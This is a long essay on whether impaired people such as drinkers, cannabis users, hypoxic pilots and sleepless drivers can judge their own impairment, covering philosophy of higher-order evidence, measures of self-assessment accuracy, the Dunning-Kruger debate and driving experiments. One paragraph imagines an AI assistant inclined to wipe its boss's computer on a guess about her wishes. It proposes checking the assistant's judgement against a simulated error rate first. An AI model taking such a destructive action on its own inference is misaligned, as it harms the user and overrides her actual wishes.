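Some philosophers think that a pilot who in fact reasoned correctly may stay confident, and there is a serious argument for this. In *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, Ye imagines a detective who has good evidence that Jack is the murderer, then learns that a drug has made his judgements about murder cases no better than coin flips. This gives him no reason to think that anyone planted the fingerprints or that the witnesses have poor eyesight. His evidence therefore still seems to support Jack's guilt, and a belief is presumably rational if the total evidence supports it. But it also seems incoherent for him to believe that Jack did it while believing that he reached this view by a method no better than flipping a coin. Ye's puzzle is that both principles look right but conflict.

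Philosophers who think the detective may keep his belief disagree about what he should think of his own reasoning. On the steadfast view, which Titelbaum and Smithies have defended in different forms, he can also dismiss the doubt about his reasoning. Others, including Lasonen-Aarnio, think he should believe both that Jack is guilty and that the evidence he has probably doesn't support this. Horowitz objects that this combination of beliefs permits very strange reasoning. For example, a doctor who works ten sleepless nights could compare her diagnoses with her own beliefs about what was wrong with the patients, find that they matched every time, and conclude that lack of sleep never affects her.

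*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* describes another difficulty for calibrationism. Before take-off, the pilot thinks that the state of her brain when she reads the dials won't affect how likely it is, given the readings, that she has enough fuel. So the plan that seems most accurate to her then is to believe whatever the readings support and ignore any later warning about hypoxia. If she gets such a warning in the air and lowers her confidence, she departs from that plan.

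The rule "stay confident if you reasoned correctly" is the best plan for a pilot who will carry it out, but hypoxia is a reason to expect that she won't. Suppose 100 pilots have heard the hypoxia warning, and each calculates that she has enough fuel, but half of them are wrong. If they follow this rule, all 100 fly on, because each thinks she reasoned correctly, and 50 run out of fuel over the Pacific. If they follow the calibrationist rule, all 100 turn back, including the 50 who could have made the trip safely. The steadfast view may be right about what the 50 accurate pilots' evidence supports, but they can't use it to find out that they are the accurate ones.

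It also can't protect people whose impairment affects what they notice. Ye gives the example of a doctor who has taken a drug that makes her miss crucial symptoms. She may reason perfectly from the symptoms she has noticed and still get the diagnosis wrong. Similarly, a driver who can't feel that his reactions have slowed may reason correctly from "I feel normal", but the feeling is mistaken.

The driver's case is simpler than the pilot's because his feeling of being fit is more like a reading on a gauge, while her calculation is an argument, which if good stays good whatever happens to her brain. Elga draws a related distinction between considered judgements, which it can be reasonable to stand by, and appearances, which we can step back from and correct, as people do when they put on tinted glasses or look in a car's side mirror. Someone could reject calibrationism about proofs and still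 accept that a drinker should discount his feeling of sobriety according to how often drinkers feel sober when they are not.

### Dreamers, drunks and the dead

*Dreams, agency, and judgement* (Soteriou, 2017) credits Bernard Williams with a well-known reply to people who doubt that they can know they are awake. Williams separated the ability to tell that you are in some state when you are in it from the ability to tell that you aren't when you aren't. A dead person can't tell that he is dead, but it doesn't follow that a living person can't tell that he is alive. Williams thought dreaming was similar, and compared it to being drugged or severely drunk. Someone in these conditions may be unable to reach any rational conclusion, but that is no reason to think that a sober, waking person can't.

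Leite's *Austin, Dreams, and Skepticism* (2009) applies this asymmetry to speech. A drunk man may slur his words and be unshakeably convinced that he isn't, but a sober man can still tell from the sound of his own voice that he is speaking clearly. The blog post *Sensitivity, Dreams, and the Cogito* (2005) extends the idea to a drug that wrecks logical thinking. People on the drug might find an invalid argument completely certain, but that doesn't oblige people who haven't taken it to doubt the arguments they find certain themselves.

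The reply shows that a high miss rate among drunk people doesn't by itself prevent sober people from knowing they are sober, but the comparison with death makes the reply look stronger than it is. Dead people never believe they are alive, so the miss rate is zero and believing you are alive is perfect evidence that you are. Drunk people sometimes believe they are sober, so how strongly a sober person's belief supports his being sober depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often sober people hold that belief than drunk people do.

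Ernest Sosa argues that dreaming is a kind of imagining, and that a dreamer no more believes he is awake than a person daydreaming about a lion believes he is in danger. If so, anyone who really believes he is awake is right, just as anyone who believes he is alive is right. Soteriou objects that this only helps someone who can tell by reflection that Sosa's theory is true, which is far from obvious. The argument also doesn't apply to drunkenness, because a drunk driver really does believe that he can drive, and acts on that belief.

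Williams's own version fits extreme drunkenness better than the milder cases in which people usually argue about whether someone can drive. A man who has had four drinks can follow a conversation and work out his share of the bill. He can still reach rational conclusions, but that ability may be impaired enough for him to misjudge how well he would drive. We can learn little about him from the asymmetry between being sober and being hardly able to stand.

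Elga gives an example in which the reply fails. You learn that someone tossed a coin while you slept. If it landed heads, they did nothing. If it landed tails, they put your brain in a vat and fed it exactly the experiences you would have had anyway. You should be seriously unsure which happened, and it would be feeble to answer that you were lucky and the coin must have landed heads. Similarly, a guest who learns that the host tossed a coin to decide whether to add Carmen's drug to the punch shouldn't be sure that her glass was clean just because she feels clear-headed. If it was clean, her head is as clear as it seems, but that doesn't help her find out whether it was.

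In these cases, unlike in ordinary life, the person has a positive reason to suspect that something is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia article, Christensen and Vavova distinguish two demands. The first is to give up any belief that you have no independent reason to trust, which quickly leads to doubting nearly everything. The second is to give up beliefs that you have good independent reason to think mistaken. Under the second demand, a person can assume at breakfast that she is sober, but she has to reconsider after her third glass of wine.

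### Believing that you are always wrong

The worst case so far has been a judgement no better than chance, but a judgement could also be worse than chance. In *I can't believe I'm stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish a faculty that is a poor guide to the truth from one that tends to be wrong. They argue that people with the first kind should hold weaker beliefs, and that no evidence could make it reasonable for people to think they are anti-experts, meaning people with the second kind.

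Suppose a driver believes that whatever he believes about his fitness to drive is false. If he believes he is fit, he should infer that he is unfit. But once he believes he is unfit, the same principle implies that he is fit. He can escape this loop only by having no view either way. If he distrusted another person's beliefs in this way, he could believe the opposite of whatever that person believed. He can't do this with his own beliefs, because each correction is another belief about his fitness, which he must also take to be false.

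He can escape it by distrusting his first impression instead of his final belief. In one of Schoenfield's examples, an oracle tells a woman that she always misreads weather evidence: signs of rain depress her so much that she invents silly arguments for sunshine, and signs of sunshine make her so afraid of disappointment that she predicts rain. She can respond coherently by expecting rain when her first judgement is that it will be sunny.

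A pilot could treat unusual confidence in the same way. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of hypoxic pilots feel exceptionally sharp, compared with 5% of other pilots, and that a pilot has a 10% chance of being hypoxic on a particular flight. If she feels exceptionally sharp, that chance rises to 57%. A misleading feeling can therefore be a useful warning to someone who knows in advance which way it misleads, although the pilot has to remember this while she feels unusually confident in her flying.

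### What a strong sense of normality is worth

Suppose one person in ten million has a paralysed left arm and doesn't know it, as can happen in anosognosia. How confident should you be that your own left arm isn't paralysed? Most people would say they are certain, because they can see the arm move.

Seeing your arm move is only limited evidence that you don't have anosognosia. Scientific American's *Mind Over Body* describes an experiment in which three women with anosognosia watched another person who wasn't moving his left arm. One said he was paralysed, but the other two said he was fine and was moving it up and down. Three patients are far too few to estimate a rate, and they were judging someone else's arm. But if two-thirds of patients also seemed to see their own arm moving, that experience would be only 1.5 times as likely in a healthy person as in a patient. It would reduce your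 chance of having the condition from one in ten million to one in fifteen million.

You would still be right to be confident, but nearly all of your confidence would come from how rare the condition is. If you woke up in a hospital ward where one patient in five had it, the same experience, felt just as strongly, would leave you with a one in seven chance of having it. Admitting that you can't be absolutely certain wouldn't help either, since a patient could say the same and carry on as before.

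Some checks depend less on your own perception. You could tape your right arm to the chair, type a message with your left hand and ask someone else to read it. If nobody has told you that your left arm is paralysed, that is also some evidence that it isn't, because people around a patient would probably mention it. Similarly, a driver could use a breathalyser or ask a sober friend. He could still misread the breathalyser or refuse to believe the friend, but that would require another mistake besides misjudging his own state.

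One proposal would have AI systems check their judgements against their own error rate. For example, an AI assistant's calculations might strongly favour wiping its boss's computer because she seems to want that. Before wiping it, the assistant would simulate using the same procedure with many imaginary bosses, whose real wishes are specified in the simulation. If the procedure was usually wrong about those wishes when it recommended wiping the computer, the assistant would leave the computer alone, however strongly its calculations favoured wiping it. This is close to what Christensen asks of Carmen, except that the assistant generates its track record by simulation. Someone still has to decide which imaginary bosses resemble the real one. If the simulation contains the same mistake about people as the procedure, the estimated error rate will be too low.

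## How the accuracy of self-assessment is measured

Researchers can only judge whether a self-report is accurate by comparing it with another measure. For a drinker, that might be breath alcohol, reaction time, weaving in a driving simulator or a test score, and these measures can disagree. Suppose two drivers both have a breath alcohol reading of 0.07% and both say "I am fine", but one weaves far more than he does sober while the other drives as usual. Both reports are correct if the standard is a legal limit of 0.08%, but the first driver's is wrong if the standard is how he drives sober. Impairment means a drop below normal performance, so comparing drivers with their sober selves tests the self-report more directly.

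The same people can even appear overconfident by one standard and underconfident by another. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) gave visual puzzles to 151 students and graduates, then asked them to estimate their rank and their score. Their estimates of their rank among 100 students averaged 58.3, although the true average is about 50. Their estimates of their score, on a scale from 0 for pure guessing to 100 for perfection, averaged 62.4, but their real average was 77.5. They therefore overrated their rank and underrated their score on the same puzzles. Moore and Healy describe this as the usual pattern on easy tasks, and the reverse as usual on difficult ones. Similarly, after three beers, a driver could easily be right about whether he drives better than most people and wrong about whether he drives as well as he does sober, or the other way around.

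Vague claims are harder still to check. Adamecz and colleagues consider the most challenging part of this research to be deciding where someone who says "I am clever" is placing themselves on a scale of ability. "I am fine" has the same problem, so in a good experiment researchers ask something more specific.

### Bias and correlation

**Average bias** is the average self-estimate minus the average true value. It can be close to zero even when members of the group are badly wrong about themselves, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. In one experiment in *Unskilled and unaware of it*, 45 students took a 20-question logic test. On average, they thought they had answered 13.3 questions correctly and had actually answered 12.9, so the bias was only 0.4. But the lowest-scoring quarter thought they had 14.2 right and had 9.6, while the highest-scoring quarter thought they had 14.0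 right and had 16.9.

**Correlation** measures how closely self-estimates rise and fall with the truth, from 1 (perfectly in step) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (perfectly opposed). On that logic test, the correlations between the students' scores and their self-estimates were between 0.05 and 0.19, so the estimates barely tracked the scores, a problem the average bias didn't show. However, correlation doesn't measure bias. If every drinker guessed exactly half of his true alcohol level, the correlation would be 1, but everyone between 0.08% and 0.16% would wrongly report being under a limit of 0.08%.

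### Yes-or-no answers and stated probabilities

To illustrate the remaining measures, suppose ten drivers each estimate the chance that they are impaired, and a simulator test then shows that five of them are.

| Stated chance of being impaired | Impaired drivers | Unimpaired drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 1 |
| 20% | 2 | 4 |

If we count any answer above 50% as a report of impairment, two of the five impaired drivers did not report being impaired, so the miss rate is 40%. The **false alarm rate** is the share of unimpaired people who report being impaired, here one in five, or 20%. Both rates are needed because someone who always reports being impaired has a miss rate of zero. The two rates also give the likelihood ratio of a report of being fine, which is 2 here because unimpaired drivers make that report 80% of the time and impaired drivers 40% of the time.

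**Calibration error** is the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Of the four drivers who gave themselves an 80% chance of being impaired, three (75%) were, a gap of 5 points. Of the six who said 20%, two (33%) were, a gap of 13 points. The average gap, weighted by the number of drivers, is 10 points.

The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting impaired as 1 and unimpaired as 0. An impaired driver who said 80% adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and one who said 20% adds 0.64. Lower scores are better. The ten drivers average 0.22, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

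We can measure discrimination without choosing a cutoff by using the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. It plots the share of impaired drivers caught against the share of unimpaired drivers falsely flagged, for every possible cutoff. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen impaired driver gave a higher figure than a randomly chosen unimpaired one, with ties counting as half. The ten drivers form 25 pairs of one impaired and one unimpaired driver. The impaired driver gave the higher figure in 12 pairs, and 11 pairs are ties, so the area is (12 + 5.5) ÷ 25 = 0.70. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect discrimination would give 1.

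A group can do very well on one of these measures and very badly on another. If all ten drivers had said 50%, their calibration would be perfect, but their answers would not discriminate at all between impaired and unimpaired drivers. If the impaired drivers had all said 10% and the unimpaired ones 5%, the area under the curve would be 1, but the miss rate would be 100% because every impaired driver would have said he was probably fine. A friend who knew that drivers answer this way could still take the keys from anyone who said more than 7%, while someone who took the answers at face value would let them all drive.

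### What meta-d′ adds

Researchers can also ask how sure people are of each answer and see whether that confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve can measure this too, but it depends on how well people do the task as well as how well they monitor themselves. A person who guesses on every question gets some right by luck, and nobody could tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones by introspection. So if alcohol makes a task harder, it will lower the area under the curve even in someone whose self-monitoring is unimpaired.

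Meta-d′ (pronounced "meta-d-prime") corrects for this. It builds on d′, which measures how well someone does the task itself. In a puzzle with two possible solutions, left and right, the formula is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is how often the person picks "left" when left is correct and F is how often they pick "left" when it is wrong. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If H is 84% and F is 16%, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2.

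Meta-d′ is the d′ that a perfect self-monitor would need to produce a person's confidence ratings. Suppose a person has a d′ of 2, but her ratings separate right from wrong answers only as well as a perfect self-monitor's would at a d′ of 1. Her meta-d′ is then 1. Dividing it by her d′ gives an efficiency of 0.5, so her confidence uses only part of the information behind her answers. An experimenter could use this ratio to find out whether alcohol damages self-monitoring itself or only the information it relies on.

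The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ can't replace the miss rate, because someone who raises all her confidence ratings can keep the same meta-d′ while becoming far too sure of herself. A friend deciding whether to let a drunk person drive needs the miss rate, which is how often people that drunk say they are fine, whichever part of their self-assessment has failed.

### The Kruger and Dunning studies

The best-known dispute about self-assessment turns largely on these questions of measurement. Kruger and Dunning ran four studies with students at Cornell University. Each student took a test and then estimated his or her standing among other students as a percentile, and in three of the studies also the number of right answers. In the humour study, the students rated 30 jokes, and the standard was the ratings of professional comedians. (Eight comedians replied, and Kruger and Dunning dropped one whose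 ratings didn't agree with the others'.)

| Test | Students | Bottom quarter's real percentile | Where they placed themselves | Right answers: believed and actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12th | 58th | not asked |
| Logic | 45 | 12th | 62nd | 14.2 and 9.6 of 20 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10th | 61st | 12.9 and 9.2 of 20 |
| Logic (card problems) | 140 | 13th | 53rd | 5.5 and 0.3 of 10 |

Scientific American points out that errors in self-assessment look larger when measured in percentiles than in right answers. On the first logic test, the lowest-scoring quarter of participants overestimated their rank by 50 percentile points, but they overestimated their number of right answers by 4.6 out of 20, or 23 percentage points.

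Kruger and Dunning explained the pattern by arguing that people who don't know the rules of grammar make mistakes and, for the same reason, can't see them. They tested this in two further experiments. In one, some weeks after the grammar test, they asked the top and bottom quarters of scorers to mark five other students' papers. The top scorers' marks had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom scorers' marks. After seeing the other papers, the top scorers raised their estimates of their own rank, but the bottom scorers did not lower theirs.

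In the other experiment, after the students had tried the card problems, a random half of them had about ten minutes of training in how to solve them. Everyone then marked each of their own answers as right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, trained students correctly marked an average of 9.3 of their 10 answers, and untrained students only 3.5, which is worse than chance. The trained students also lowered their estimate of how many they had got right from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

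Kruger and Dunning limit this explanation to skills that consist mostly of knowledge. A bad golfer who knows the game can see that his shot went wrong, and a basketball coach may understand the sport perfectly and know he can't dunk. A drunk driver also still knows how to drive, so if he doesn't realize he's driving badly, it's probably because he doesn't notice his weaving or doesn't take it seriously.

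### Regression to the mean

Critics argue that regression to the mean would produce the main result even if low scorers were no worse than others at judging their own performance. When two measurements are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme on one are, on average, less extreme on the other.

If test scores and self-estimates both follow a normal curve and have a correlation of 0.3, the lowest-scoring quarter will average 1.27 standard deviations below the mean score. Their self-estimates will average only 0.3 × 1.27 = 0.38 standard deviations below the mean self-estimate. As a group, they therefore place themselves 0.89 standard deviations too high, and the top quarter place themselves 0.89 too low, even though the calculation applies the same relationship between scores and self-estimates to everyone.

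Kruger and Dunning anticipated this objection and replied that regression alone should make the top quarter as wrong as the bottom quarter, but the bottom quarter's errors were nearly four times as large. Krueger (a different psychologist from Kruger) and Mueller responded in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002). Most people rate themselves above average, and if everyone's self-estimate goes up by the same amount, low scorers' overestimates grow while high scorers' underestimates shrink.

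Their explanation fits the humour study well. The students placed themselves at the 66th percentile on average, and their self-ratings had a correlation of 0.39 with their performance. Judging by the published test statistic, the self-ratings had a standard deviation of about 18 points, compared with 29 for real percentile ranks. A straight line fitted to these figures rises by 0.39 × 18 ÷ 29 = 0.24 points for each point of real rank. The bottom quarter were 38 points below the middle, so the line puts their self-rating 0.24 × 38 ≈ 9 points below the average of 66, at 57, and they rated themselves at 58.

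Regression can also distort the results through what McIntosh and Della Sala call "double dipping" in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (The Psychologist). Most studies use the same test score twice, once to sort people into quarters and once to calculate how wrong their self-estimates were. Suppose a student who normally gets 12 out of 20 expects 12 but has an unlucky day and gets 9. Her bad luck moves her towards the bottom quarter and also turns her sensible estimate into an overestimate of 3. Researchers can avoid this by sorting people on one set of questions and measuring their errors on another.

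### What regression leaves unexplained

Even if the pattern is a statistical artefact, low scorers may not know how they did. Aronson (2022), in *When I use a word . . . . Too much healthcare*, thinks the best evidence against the effect may be that random numbers can reproduce it. If everyone picked a percentile at random, the bottom quarter would place themselves at the 50th on average, nearly 40 points too high. But then nobody would know anything about their own performance.

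Regression to the mean results from a weak correlation, so it doesn't explain why the correlation is weak, or why people overestimate themselves on average. A reader commenting on *Double-Dipping in Dunning—Kruger*, a blog post about the studies, argues that a sensible person with little evidence should guess that he is about average. That would explain low scorers who place themselves near the 50th percentile, but not those who place themselves at the 60th.

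A "miss" is a below-average scorer who rates himself above average. If self-ratings had a correlation of 0.3 with scores and there were no general optimism, 46% of the second-lowest quarter and 35% of the lowest quarter would be misses. If everyone also rated himself 0.4 standard deviations too high, the figures would be 62% and 51%. With a correlation of 0.8 and no general optimism, they would be 34% and 7%. The miss rate therefore falls as performance gets worse, even if regression to the mean produces the whole pattern. But when the correlation is weak, the rate falls too slowly for a drinker's "I am fine" to be strong evidence that he is unimpaired.

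### The replies

The training experiment is Kruger and Dunning's best answer to the critics. The students' scores were already fixed when the training began, so regression can't explain why the trained students revised their estimates. The experiment shows that missing knowledge can keep people from seeing their mistakes, but not that this is why low scorers overestimate themselves on most tests. The students who got almost no card problems right had probably kept applying the same wrong rule, which felt right to them because they believed it.

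In *Why the unskilled are unaware*, Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008), including Kruger and Dunning, addressed the statistical criticism directly. They studied course exams and debating tournaments, where people had plenty of experience on which to base their estimates, and corrected for unreliable tests. In other studies they offered incentives for accurate estimates, in case low scorers knew how poorly they had done but preferred not to admit it. They report that poor performers still lacked insight into their shortcomings.

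Wishful thinking may still be part of why low performers overestimate themselves. Kim, Chiu and Bregant (2015), in *Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It*, had people complete a task about visual puns and then varied how much the task seemed to reflect on them. Low performers overestimated themselves less when the task seemed to reflect on them less. Drivers who are proud of their driving could well overestimate themselves for the same reason.

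Another criticism is that people's self-assessments depend on how hard the task seems. As Ehrlinger and colleagues describe it, Burson, Larrick and Klayman gave people tasks that seemed either easy or hard. After the easy tasks, people of all skill levels thought they had beaten most others, so the worst performers looked very overconfident. After the hard ones, everyone thought they had done badly, so the best performers looked underconfident. Ehrlinger and colleagues object that Kruger and Dunning's tests weren't easy, since average scores ran from 49% to 66%. That is a fair point about those tests, but Burson's result still matters for impairment. If drink makes driving feel hard, drunk drivers may correctly rate themselves lower because the task feels hard, even if they can't tell how well they are driving. A drug that made driving feel easy would be dangerous because impaired drivers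 might then rate themselves too highly.

The puzzle experiment by McIntosh and colleagues is the most careful test of the double burden. They used 48 puzzles to measure each person's skill and a separate 90 to measure errors in self-assessment, so the same answers didn't count towards both measures. Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more. They were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as meta-d′ had a correlation of 0.66 with d′. But efficiency, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, was no lower among poor performers. They had less information, but the experiment found no sign that they used it less well. Their confidence averaged about 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 4, well below the best performers' average and about the same as the best performers' confidence in their wrong answers.

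McIntosh and colleagues conclude that the Kruger-Dunning pattern comes from noisy self-estimates and a general bias rather than poor insight. That seems right for this sort of puzzle. It also makes sense of Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths's finding that low scorers misjudge their own answers more often, since people with less information would do that even if their self-monitoring were good. McIntosh and colleagues allow for exceptions where a person misunderstands the task, and the card problems seem to be one.

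Researchers still disagree about whether the lowest scorers are especially poor at judging their own performance. The British data that Adamecz and colleagues analysed suggest that they are, but *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023) reports that a similar analysis of percentile self-ratings found little evidence of this.

### An experiment that would test the argument

A direct test would take the same people through several levels of impairment, from none to severe. For alcohol, each volunteer could receive a placebo and three different doses on four separate days, in random order. The drinks would be disguised as well as possible so that volunteers couldn't judge their impairment by counting them. The experimenters would measure severity by how much worse each person drove than when sober. They would use one drive to decide how impaired someone is and a second to check the self-report,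 so that chance variation in a single drive wouldn't affect both.

Researchers have to ask the same question at every level of impairment. "Is your driving worse than normal right now?" is better than "Are you fine?" Volunteers could answer it first with a yes or no and then with a probability. "Would you drive home?" should be asked separately, because the answer also depends on how much risk a person will accept.

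Researchers use the placebo days to measure the false alarm rate, which is how often volunteers say they are impaired after taking a placebo. Without those days, a volunteer who always says "impaired" would appear accurate, and so would a language model that tends to answer yes.

Experimenters should publish every answer at each severity as well as the average, because an average can hide the people of most concern, those who don't notice that they are impaired. Suppose ten severely impaired people rate their impairment out of 10, and the average is 6. All ten may have said 6, or eight may have said 7.5 and two 0, in which case a fifth of them noticed nothing.

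Finding people who are severely impaired but don't realize it takes more volunteers than most laboratories use. If 20 severely impaired people all say they are impaired, the true proportion who fail to notice could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 5% would require 59 people, all of whom recognize their impairment. Testing the same 20 people three times each would not be a substitute, because someone who can't tell he is drunk the first time may not be able to tell the next time either.

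## Experiments on people impaired by alcohol, cannabis, lost sleep and low oxygen

Researchers have given volunteers alcohol or cannabis, kept them awake, or reduced their oxygen supply, then asked how impaired they felt. Most published results are averages, which show whether people rate themselves lower when their performance drops, but not how many fail to notice any impairment. A few studies report enough data to roughly estimate this miss rate or set limits on it.

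### Alcohol near the legal limit

The German trial of 90 social drinkers comes closest to giving a miss rate for alcohol. Each volunteer drank on two days at least a week apart. Köchling and colleagues tested their breath every 45 to 60 minutes and asked them to guess each reading, which produced 482 readings paired with guesses. In 14 of these, the volunteer was over the German driving limit of 0.05% but thought he was under it. In another 82, he was over the limit but thought he had only just reached it. In 106 more, he guessed 0.05% or less and wasn't over the limit. In the remaining 280, he presumably guessed more than 0.05%, but it isn't clear how many of these readings were over the limit. If all of them were, the volunteers missed 14 of 376 over-limit readings, or about 4%. If none were, they missed 14 of 96, or about 15%.

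A driver who thinks he is exactly at the limit may decide he can still legally drive, and Köchling and colleagues count such guesses as unsafe. If we count them as misses too, the miss rate is at least 26%. Most misses were modest by either standard, and the volunteers who wrongly thought they were under the limit had an average reading of about 0.07%. The published counts aren't broken down further by alcohol level, so we can't tell from them whether the miss rate falls as people get drunker.

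Practice made the volunteers more accurate on average, but it didn't make them safer. On the first day, those who said they had just reached the 0.05% limit had an average reading of about 0.045%. On the second day, the average was 0.050%, but because they no longer erred on the side of caution, more of them were over the limit when they said they had reached it. The 62 volunteers who were told when they passed the limit did no better than the 28 who weren't. The largest underestimate among those who said they had just reached the limit came from someone who was at about 0.09%.

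As the volunteers drank more, they underestimated their alcohol level by more. The error is the reading minus the guess, so it grows whenever someone repeats the same low guess as their level rises. A volunteer who always guesses 0.05% is off by 0.01 percentage points at 0.06% and by 0.06 points at 0.11%, and many guesses were exactly 0.05%. The guesses rose more slowly than the alcohol levels, but that doesn't mean drinking had damaged people's ability to sense how drunk they were, because a sober person guessing strangers' alcohol levels would probably make the same pattern of errors. People who drank fast also misjudged themselves more on the first day, perhaps because they had less time to notice the effects.

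The German trial measured breath alcohol but didn't test anyone's driving. *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving* (Lowrie and Brownlow, 2020) tested 30 young adults on driving simulators in three conditions: after a normal night's sleep, after 24 hours awake, and after enough white wine to take them just past the Scottish limit (equivalent to 0.05% blood alcohol). The volunteers rated their ability to drive from 1 (unable) to 5 (completely capable).

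| | Rested | 24 hours awake | After wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated ability to drive, out of 5 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Average reaction time | 2.23 s | 2.86 s | 2.34 s |
| Average deviation from the ideal path when changing lanes | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Self-rated ability after a cup of coffee | 4.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

After the wine, the volunteers drove worse and gave themselves much lower ratings. Lowrie and Brownlow give only averages and standard deviations for the ratings, but if the ratings roughly followed a normal curve, we estimate that about 21% of the drinkers gave themselves a 4 or a 5, meaning they still thought they could drive.

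This is a much bigger loss of confidence than Garrisson, Scholey and colleagues found in their simulator experiment, where 17 people with slightly more alcohol in their blood rated their driving only about 3 points out of 100 lower than after a placebo. Part of the gap is probably due to the questions, since Garrisson's volunteers rated how they had driven and the Scottish ones rated whether they could drive. Another likely reason is that the Scottish volunteers knew they had been drinking, because they had just finished a dose of wine in ten minutes and there was no placebo. A person who knows how much he has drunk can lower his rating without feeling any different, so his rating is mainly useful to people who don't know how much he drank.

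### Cannabis and the return of confidence

After smoking cannabis, people can feel ready to drive before their driving ability has recovered. Marcotte, Umlauf and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Performance and Cannabis Users’ Perception of Safety*, gave 191 regular cannabis users a cigarette containing 13.4% THC (the main intoxicating substance in cannabis), 5.9% THC or almost none. Neither the volunteers nor the staff knew who had which. The volunteers smoked as they would at home to get high, then drove a simulator for about 25 minutes at a time over the next few hours. Before each drive, the experimenters asked them to rate their impairment from 0 to 100 and to say whether they would drive as they were. The experimenters then combined swerving, variation in speed, the ability to follow another car and success at a side task into a single driving score.

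| Time after smoking | How much worse the THC groups drove than the placebo group, in standard deviations | THC smokers who would drive |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.59 | 47.5% |
| 1 hour 30 minutes | 0.55 | 68.6% |
| 3 hours 30 minutes | 0.29 (possibly chance) | 90% |
| 4 hours 30 minutes | −0.03 | 93.2% |

Between 30 and 90 minutes after smoking, the volunteers' driving hardly changed, but the share willing to drive rose from under half to more than two-thirds, and they rated themselves as less impaired. So two groups with the same average impairment can have quite different miss rates, depending on how long ago they took the drug. The argument for believing the drinker relies on the miss rate depending on severity, but here it also depended on time.

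To estimate the miss rate, we need to know who was impaired. Marcotte and colleagues classified smokers as impaired if their driving worsened by more than a cutoff that only 15% of the placebo group exceeded. By this standard, 45.6% of the THC smokers were impaired at 30 minutes. We don't know how many of them were among the 47.5% who would drive, so in principle the miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

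An hour later, the average driving score and its spread were almost the same as at 30 minutes, so we can reasonably assume that about 45.6% of the smokers were still impaired. But 68.6% were now willing to drive. The two shares add up to 114.2%, so at least 14.2% of all the smokers, or 31% of the impaired ones, must have been willing to drive while impaired. If willingness to drive were unrelated to impairment, 68.6% of the impaired smokers would have been willing.

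A willing answer was weak evidence that someone had recovered. Four and a half hours after smoking, the same people were driving about as well as the placebo group, and 93.2% of them said they would drive. A willing answer was about twice as likely from someone who had recovered as from someone who had smoked half an hour earlier (93.2% against 47.5%), and only 1.4 times as likely as from someone who had smoked an hour and a half earlier. These likelihood ratios are far below the 19 in the party example. They would probably be somewhat higher if we could leave out the smokers who weren't impaired, but "I'd drive" would be strong evidence only if impaired smokers were much less willing to drive than unimpaired ones.

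Doing the drive didn't make people much better at judging it, and the same people could seem overconfident or overcautious depending on the question. Afterwards, the THC smokers rated their own driving lower than the placebo group did only at the 30-minute test. An hour later they were still driving worse, but their ratings no longer differed clearly from the placebo group's. At every test, however, they reported a larger effect of the drug on their driving than the placebo group did. Before the last drive, they still rated their own impairment higher than the placebo group did, although by then they were driving just as well.

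Some of these answers probably reflect what people believed they had smoked. In the THC groups, 92% correctly guessed that their cigarette contained THC, but nearly half of the placebo group wrongly guessed the same. The amount of THC was also a poor guide to how impaired someone was. People who smoked the weaker cigarettes had more THC in their blood on average than people who smoked the stronger ones, apparently because of how they smoked them, and blood THC levels had almost no relation to how well people drove. A friend who knows how many drinks someone has had can make a fair guess at how impaired he is, but this works much less well with cannabis, so the friend has to rely more on the smoker's own report.

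Hartley, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *Can inhaled cannabis users accurately evaluate impaired driving ability?*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They studied 30 young men, half of whom smoked one or two joints a day and half one or two a week. On three days, each man smoked a tobacco cigarette containing a placebo, 10 mg of THC or 30 mg, taking a two-second puff every 20 seconds so that all inhaled alike. Before each round of tests, he rated his confidence that he could drive safely from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these ratings with how much he weaved in a half-hour simulator drive and how fast he reacted.

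The men's confidence fell sharply, most of all an hour after the stronger dose, and was still below its starting level eight hours later. Over the whole period, every extra 10 mg of THC lowered it by about 3.5 points on average. Men who weaved more also tended to be less confident, even after allowing for the dose and the time since smoking. But weaving, dose, time and type of user together explained only 17% of the variation in confidence. When Hartley and colleagues replaced weaving with the men's ratings of their own sleepiness, the figure rose to 34%. The men seem to have judged their fitness to drive partly by how sleepy they felt, which would also explain why their confidence stayed low late in the day.

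Hartley and colleagues conclude that cannabis users, unlike drinkers, have some insight into their impairment. But they didn't give anyone alcohol, so their comparison with drinkers depends on other people's experiments, mainly the one with 17 drivers. They also mention an experiment by Ogourtsova and colleagues in which about half of the young occasional users thought 13 mg of THC hadn't affected their driving, although they felt less safe to drive than if they hadn't smoked.

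The results of both trials could be right, because participants answered different questions in each. A smoker whose confidence drops from 90 to 70 has noticed something, but he may still be confident enough to say yes when asked whether he would drive.

### One night without sleep

The Scottish volunteers drove worse after a sleepless night than after the wine. Compared with when they were rested, their reactions were 0.63 seconds slower after the sleepless night and 0.12 seconds slower after the wine. One sleep-deprived volunteer fell asleep at the simulator and veered off the road. Lost sleep affected some people badly and others only slightly. The volunteers noticed that something was wrong, since their average rating of their ability to drive fell by more than two points out of five.

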